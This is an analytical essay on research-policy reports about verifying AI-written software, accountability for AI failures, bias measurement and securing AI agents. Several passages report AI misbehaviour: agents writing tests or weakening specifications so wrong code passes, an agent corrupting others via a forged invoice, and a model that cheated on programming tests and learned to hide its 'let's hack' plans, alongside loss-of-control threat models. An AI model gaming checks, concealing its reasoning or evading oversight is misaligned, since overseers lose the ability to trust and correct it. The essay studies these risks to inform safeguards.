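Explicit rules work well when someone can state exactly what must be true. For example, a company could use ordinary software to block its AI agent from sending files to outside addresses. The rule wouldn't make the agent harder to fool, but it would limit the damage if someone did fool it.

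The paper's suggestion to build established science into learning systems has similar strengths. Gil and Selman warned that patterns learned from data often violate physical laws, especially outside the range of the training data. A flood model that has to conserve mass can't predict water that has no source, however unusual the storm. Research on such systems is worth funding whether or not neural networks can reason.

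Jenkins and colleagues asked for "substantial investment" without naming a sum. Since then, private companies have paid for most of the models that made their premises about labels and reasoning outdated. The case for public money is stronger for work on brittleness, because progress there has been slower and a failure can hurt people who never chose to use the system.

### Software that nobody has read

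The CCC returned to neuro-symbolic methods in 2026, this time for software. *Engineering Trustworthy, Large-Scale Software Systems with AI* (Mackoul, 2026) describes the Beyond Code workshop, which the CCC held with the IEEE Computer Society in San Francisco on 25 and 26 February. In the workshop report, Burns and colleagues cite 2025 surveys in which 83.5 to 90 percent of software developers used AI in their work.

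One of the two main problems they diagnose is that ordinary language loses part of what people mean. A manager who asks for a program to delete inactive accounts may mean accounts unused for two years, except those with unpaid bills. The request contains neither condition, so the AI model has to guess, and the finished code doesn't show that it guessed.

The other is that AI produces code faster than people can check it. Reviewers get tired and tend to trust the machine. Automated tests don't necessarily help, because an AI agent can write many tests that run most of the code but treat its wrong behaviour as correct. Working outside the CCC, Aleti, Ray and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* that human capacity becomes the limit if people must verify everything AI produces. Both groups offer expert judgement here rather than measurements.

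Burns and colleagues propose the following cycle:

1. The AI model questions the user to bring out unstated assumptions.
2. It writes the program along with a formal specification, which is a precise logical statement of what the program must do.
3. A solver or theorem prover, which applies fixed rules of logic, checks the program against the specification.
4. If the check fails, the model receives the reason, such as a step that the prover could not establish.
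5. The model revises its work, and the cycle repeats until the check succeeds.

A successful proof covers every input the specification allows, not only those somebody tested. It could also let a person review a short specification instead of a long program.

### A proof of the wrong thing

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may leave out something the user needs. Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, but the specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list is useless, but the prover will correctly certify it because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The table shows what happens for the input 2, 1, 2 as the specification improves.

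| What the specification requires | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It is also as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains every value in the input | 1, 1, 2 |
| It is in order and contains each value exactly as often as the input does | None |

Even the last specification doesn't require the program to be fast. A program could meet it by trying every arrangement of the numbers until it found one in order. For 20 different numbers there are about 2.4 quintillion arrangements, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 77 years. This is a concern for AI-written software because Burns and colleagues found that models often write code that works but is slow or insecure.

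The proposed cycle could make matters worse. Burns and colleagues would let the model revise both the specification and the code until they agree, and the easiest way to reach agreement is often to weaken the specification. They propose safeguards, including a record of how the user's request became a specification and continual comparison of the specification with the code and tests. But if one model writes all three from the same misunderstanding, they will agree and still be wrong. Having a different model write the hostile tests, as they suggest, would help, but at some point a person has to confirm that the specification captures what they want.

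### New models or existing ones

Burns and colleagues say their plan requires new models "built from the ground up" for neuro-symbolic work. They describe current code models as mainly passive text generators that can't keep track of a specification.

Four days after the CCC announced the report, Anthropic published strong evidence against that requirement. Dozens of agents running a general-purpose model had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents took 11 days and wrote the proof in 13 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For comparison, Gil and Selman had hoped for a system that could read a textbook and work through the exercises by 2034.

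The agents did lose track of the project at first, much as Burns and colleagues would have predicted. Anthropic solved this with Prove2Me, a platform that recorded which statements depended on which and showed agents what remained to be proved. In November the company repeated the proof without the platform. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents with general tools and a shared database finished in 28.7 hours. They had a head start, including a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof.

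These results support the method Burns and colleagues recommend, in which a symbolic checker accepts or rejects what a neural network proposes. They also show that the two parts can be separate products. A purpose-built model might be cheaper or more reliable, but it is no longer plausible that large-scale formal proof requires one.

Mathematics is the easier case, however, because the specification already exists. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. A comparison program confirmed that the statement the agents had proved matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who was working on his own computer-checked proof, compiled the code and repeated the comparison, as he explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026). People can therefore know what the code proves without reading its 13 million lines. The agents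 could also follow a published human proof, while a company writing a new payroll system has no equivalent to follow.

Verifying software also depends on more machinery than verifying a mathematical proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw that let the security firm get Lean to accept a bogus proof. In an extreme case, a function for cutting up text returned nothing according to its logical definition, but returned the whole text when it ran as compiled code. The two results contradicted each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The flaw affected only proofs that rely on the compiler, which Anthropic's proof does not, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. A mathematician can leave the compiler out, but a program has to run, so a mismatch between the logic and the compiled code can undermine even a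 correct proof about the program.

Some software tasks come with something close to a specification. Burns and colleagues recommend using AI to translate old programs into safer languages, for example from C++ to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Engineers can check directly that the new program does what the old one did, apart from the errors, so translation looks like the best place to start.

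For new software, the bottleneck is likely to be finding out what people want and writing it down correctly. Research on that needs far less computing power than building a new model, so it suits universities better. Researchers could start by giving people specifications with a missing condition, like the ones in the sorting example, and counting how often people notice the gap.

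## Accountability: who answers when an AI system fails, and on what evidence

Proofs and monitors make failures less likely, but some systems will still fail, and somebody then has to answer for the harm. Causal responsibility, legal liability and accountability are easy to confuse. People are causally responsible if they contributed to the harm, legally liable if a court can punish them or order them to pay, and accountable if they must explain what happened and put it right, even if nobody broke the law.

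In 2020, Jenkins and colleagues listed six parties who might be to blame when AI goes wrong: the theoretician behind the algorithm, the software developer, the engineer who trained and tested the system, the specialist in how people use machines who advised on the design, the company that built the AI into a product, and the person operating it. They said blame could fall on "any or all of the above", but noticed an early tendency to blame the operator.

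### A crash with a supervisor at the wheel

In March 2018 an Uber test car was driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking when its own software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

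Causal responsibility therefore extends to nearly everyone on the list. The developers left out a common kind of pedestrian, the testers missed the omission, and whoever designed the supervisor's job expected one person to stay alert for hours while almost nothing happened. Even the theoretician contributed, though only in that the car depended on earlier research. Nobody would punish a theoretician for that, so causal contribution alone can't determine who should be held accountable.

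Legal liability was much narrower. Uber quickly settled with members of Herzberg's family, and a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had neglected her job, so the conviction had some justification. But she was the only person the criminal courts punished, which fits the tendency Jenkins and colleagues described.

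Topcu and colleagues raised three questions about liability in *Assured Autonomy*:

- Who is responsible when a fully autonomous system causes a loss?
- Who is responsible when a person and a system were working together and it isn't clear which was at fault?
- Would liability waivers for manufacturers or operators reduce the pressure to build safe vehicles?

The Tempe crash falls under the second question, and the operator's phone use made it an unusually easy case. Suppose instead that an operator is watching the road and the car alerts her one second before a collision, when she needs two seconds to react. Although she was in the driver's seat, she could not have prevented the crash, however careful she was. Topcu and colleagues note that a system can cause a fault by giving its operator wrong, insufficient or late information. A driverless taxi raises the first question because it has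 no operator to blame, so attention turns to the company.

Topcu and colleagues leave their questions open but require any answer to place legal and moral responsibility only with people and organisations, so a company can't escape it by saying that the software decided. They also want governments to stop unjustified shifts of liability, for example from developers to operators or insurers.

Fairly deciding who is responsible for a failure requires evidence of what the system did. Topcu and colleagues point out that investigators can trace a failure more easily if the system always takes the same action in the same state, because they can then replay the events. A system that keeps learning may have changed by the time they examine it, so its owner would have to preserve the exact version that failed, along with its inputs.

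The CCC returned to the subject in a 2023 reply to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy. According to Hunter (2023), in *CCC Responds to NTIA Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, the reply covered methods of accountability, levels of audit, who should be subject to them, and barriers to transparency. NTIA's final report (2024) notes that many commenters agreed that accountability should cover a system's whole life and supply chain. NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* adds that accountability demands should depend on the level of risk. This spreads duties across most of the six candidates, but someone still has to decide what counts as failing each duty.

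### Measuring trust and bias

A requirement that an AI system be "fair" or "explainable" is hard to enforce without a way to measure whether the system meets it. In August 2022 the CCC held a workshop on trustworthy AI in Atlanta with specialists in operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. One discussion group concluded that trust in a system had no clearly defined and widely accepted measure, according to *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (Dickerson, Dilkina and colleagues, 2023).

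Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech argued there that an explanation should help people rely on a system only where it is dependable, instead of simply increasing their trust in it. Riedl reported that non-experts had unwarranted faith in numbers and trusted a system more when its explanation contained them. A company therefore can't show that its explanations work by showing that customers find them convincing. A better test would be to give people a mix of correct and incorrect answers and count how often the explanations help them reject the incorrect ones.

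Bias is easier to measure, but the measurements can mislead. Kristian Lum, then at Twitter, told the workshop that common measures of bias increase with the number of groups compared, even when the increase is only statistical noise.

Suppose a system makes errors for exactly 10 percent of people in every group, and is tested on 100 people from each. Chance alone can produce 8 errors in one group and 13 in another, even though the system is equally accurate for both. The standard deviation of each group's measured error rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. With two groups, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured error rates is about 3.4 points. With ten groups it is about 9.2 points, because extreme results are more likely to appear when more groups are tested.

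Suppose a regulator forbids any gap above 5 points. This perfectly even system would fail about one time in five if the company tested two groups, and more than nine times in ten if it tested ten. The rule would therefore give companies a reason to test fewer groups. Testing 10,000 people per group would reduce the expected gap for ten groups to about 0.9 points, but small minorities may not have that many people to test. Lum proposed a corrected measure that allows for the noise.

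Lum also warned that a small measured gap doesn't prove fairness. If the true error rates were 10 percent in one group and 15 percent in another, the second group's measured error rate would be no higher than the first's in about one in six tests with 100 people per group.

Other speakers described problems that larger samples wouldn't solve. Maria De-Arteaga of the University of Texas at Austin discussed software that inferred people's gender from their written biographies. It was more accurate for people who wrote in the way society expects of their gender. A system that equalises results between the inferred groups can therefore still harm people whose gender the software got wrong. Nikhil Garg of Cornell Tech discussed New York City's 311 service, which relies on residents to report infrastructure problems. Residents of some areas report more than residents of others, so a lack of complaints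 is weak evidence that the city is serving an area well.

The workshop identified these problems but did not produce a standard. *Making a Case for Research Collaboration Between Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research* (Kulkarni, Brero and colleagues, 2025) closed the series with five recommendations for how the two fields could work together. The recommendation closest to a standard was a call for shared benchmark datasets.

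### Who should set the standards

Statisticians can say how large a gap chance would produce, but not how large a real gap society should tolerate, or whether wrongly refusing a loan is worse than wrongly granting one. Venkatasubramanian, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Interdisciplinary Approaches to Understanding Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Society*, argued that computer scientists should work out what values such as fairness and privacy mean together with humanists and social scientists. They wanted the collaboration to start before engineers build a system, because adding ethics to a finished product rarely succeeds. They proposed large research centres led jointly by the three fields, grants lasting longer than the usual two or three years, and new ways to evaluate joint work.

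That would bring in more kinds of expert, but the people AI systems affect would still be missing. The CCC went further in its May 2023 workshop on community-driven research, where about half of the 53 attendees were members of, or advocates for, communities that AI systems severely affect. The workshop's report, *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society* (Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues, 2024), recommends that these communities help define both the problems and the solutions, and that funders pay them for the work.

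Experts might miss problems like the one a participant described, in which a deaf woman had been told that she could get updates on her place in a kidney transplant queue only by phone. The list could have ranked every patient correctly and still failed her, and comparing error rates would not have revealed the problem.

The 2024 report also raises the question of how communities could collect their own evidence, for instance by recording home valuations to check whether appraisal algorithms treat them fairly. This is a good idea, but Lum's problem also applies here, since one neighbourhood may have only a few dozen sales. Residents know which harms to look for and statisticians know how many cases are needed, so each would make the other's work more useful.

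The report also recommends that somebody monitor automated systems continuously and be able to ban harmful ones. It says that whoever makes a system should have to show, as far as possible, that it is safe and beneficial before deploying it. At present, users often have to prove harm afterwards. The organisers did not invite people from industry and government, so that the others could speak freely. The recommendations therefore give a clear account of what affected people want, but hardly anyone who would have to pay for the safety evidence was there to discuss the cost.

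### The 2026 reply on AI agents

AI agents make it harder to establish who did what. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public how to secure them. The CRA and the CCC answered in March with *CRA and CCC’s Response to the Notice of Request for Information* (Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues, 2026), which describes existing security models as inadequate for autonomous agents.

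They identify a gap in the delegation of credentials, which is how a person gives an agent permission to act for them. If an employee gives an agent her password and it deletes a file, the company's records will show that she deleted it. A separate credential could name both the agent and the employee, allow the agent to read one folder, and expire on Friday. Identity specialists are working on the problem too. A group at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, sent NIST its own reply, *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026).

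Greenstadt and colleagues also warn that one compromised agent can corrupt the decisions of others within hours. For example, an agent that reads invoices might accept a forged bank account number, a second might copy it into the supplier list, and a third might send the money. The third agent would have made the payment while following its instructions correctly. Greenstadt and colleagues give no case or measurement to show that failures spread within hours. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, likewise expected failures between agents to become more prominent, but added that they are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory.

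Agents act by calling software tools, and ordinary software can record each call, its time and its result. The reply's claim that a way to audit an agent's actions "does not currently exist" is therefore wrong if taken literally. Song and colleagues had already listed event loggers among the conventional monitoring methods that developers can add to many kinds of AI system.

The claim is much stronger if an audit has to establish why the agent acted. Song and colleagues report that tools for tracing a model's behaviour to its inputs are often unreliable. A model's written reasoning may also differ from what led to its answer. In the invoice example, a good log would show where the false number entered and which agents passed it on. That is often enough to decide which company must answer, even if nobody can explain the first agent's mistake. NIST could therefore ask for complete, tamper-resistant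 logs without waiting for research on explaining model behaviour.

### Can human reviewers carry the responsibility?

Greenstadt and colleagues want NIST to turn the phrase "human in the loop" into practices that people can test. NIST can't force companies to adopt its guidance, but many treat it as a benchmark. The reply asks for guidance on AI coding agents that would define:

1. accountable human roles, such as code owner, security reviewer and model operator;
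2. points at which a person must review or approve what the AI has written;
3. documentation of where the code came from, its limitations and what the agent changed;
4. measurements and criteria for deciding when human oversight is adequate in high-risk settings.

The first three would help investigators after a failure. Whether they would prevent one depends on how much a person can check, and AI already writes code faster than people can review it. If an agent proposes 500 changes a day, a reviewer with eight hours has just under a minute for each. Spending five minutes on each would take almost 42 hours, which is more than five reviewers' work. The reply also warns that agents can act too fast for anyone to stop a malicious action.

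A named reviewer with one minute per change is in much the same position as the supervisor in Tempe. The company can point to a responsible person, but that person has little chance of catching the fault. Naming someone improves accountability only if that person has the time and knowledge to assess the change and the authority to reject it.

The fourth request is therefore the most valuable. A company could measure its reviewers by planting known faults among the real changes, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners check. If reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted faults, the company could estimate a detection rate of 90 percent, with a plausible range of about 78 to 97 percent. It could then reduce the reviewers' workload until the rate was acceptable, or keep agents off tasks where reviewers could not reach an acceptable rate. Planted faults may be easier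 to spot than real ones, so the estimate would probably be too high.

In May, NIST published its overview of the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026). It found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that these threats are holding back adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information, and promote standards. Because the CCC was one of many asking for guidance, NIST is more likely to act, but it would be harder to attribute any action to the CCC.

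### Prior approval of university research

Greenstadt and colleagues are much less supportive of oversight of universities. They object to an unnamed university system's proposal to require advance approval of AI research from "AI Risk Officers." They ask who would have the expertise for the job, whether researchers could continue without approval, and whether whole fields might stagnate.

The worry about expertise is reasonable, but it applies equally to the expert reviewers they want companies to appoint. Their better argument is that academic and industrial work affect the public at different times and on different scales. A study of agents in a sealed test network endangers few people, while a commercial release may reach millions. This argument also makes the objection compatible with the 2024 recommendation that makers show a system is safe before they deploy it.

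However, some academic experiments do reach the public. An agent that a student releases on the open internet can send messages to strangers just as a commercial one can. Universities already require ethics boards to approve research on human subjects in advance, and the reply doesn't explain why AI research should be different. Five of its six authors work at universities, so they have an interest in the answer. Universities could meet most of their concerns by requiring approval only for experiments that might affect people or systems outside the laboratory.

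### Agents that break the rules without an attacker

An agent can also cause harm without being compromised. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) explicitly included this risk, giving the example of models that "pursue misaligned objectives". Greenstadt and colleagues address it briefly, mentioning role-playing experiments in which agents pursued their goals by unexpected methods and warning that agents with conflicting goals may do things their operators wouldn't approve of. They treat this mainly as a problem of interaction between agents. They don't discuss whether a single agent might evade its overseers, and they propose no test for it.

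Song and colleagues make tests for the risk of losing control of AI systems a research priority. Their report came out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. The proposed tests would assess whether a system can do things such as evade oversight or acquire money and computing power, and how often it tends to do them against its developers' wishes. Researchers would also try to estimate the probability that each method of control works.

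Experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was, and Song and colleagues judged that the systems of early 2025 were not capable of it. But they described a model that had written "let's hack" in its reasoning before cheating on programming tests. When the developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them.

The comparison is a little unfair to the CCC, because the Singapore document is a broad research agenda and the reply is a short answer about security. Still, the omission weakens the reply's proposals. A reviewer who relies on an agent's stated reasons could approve a harmful change if the agent has learned to conceal its plan. Approval points also work only if the agent goes through them, and testing before release is the safest way to check this.
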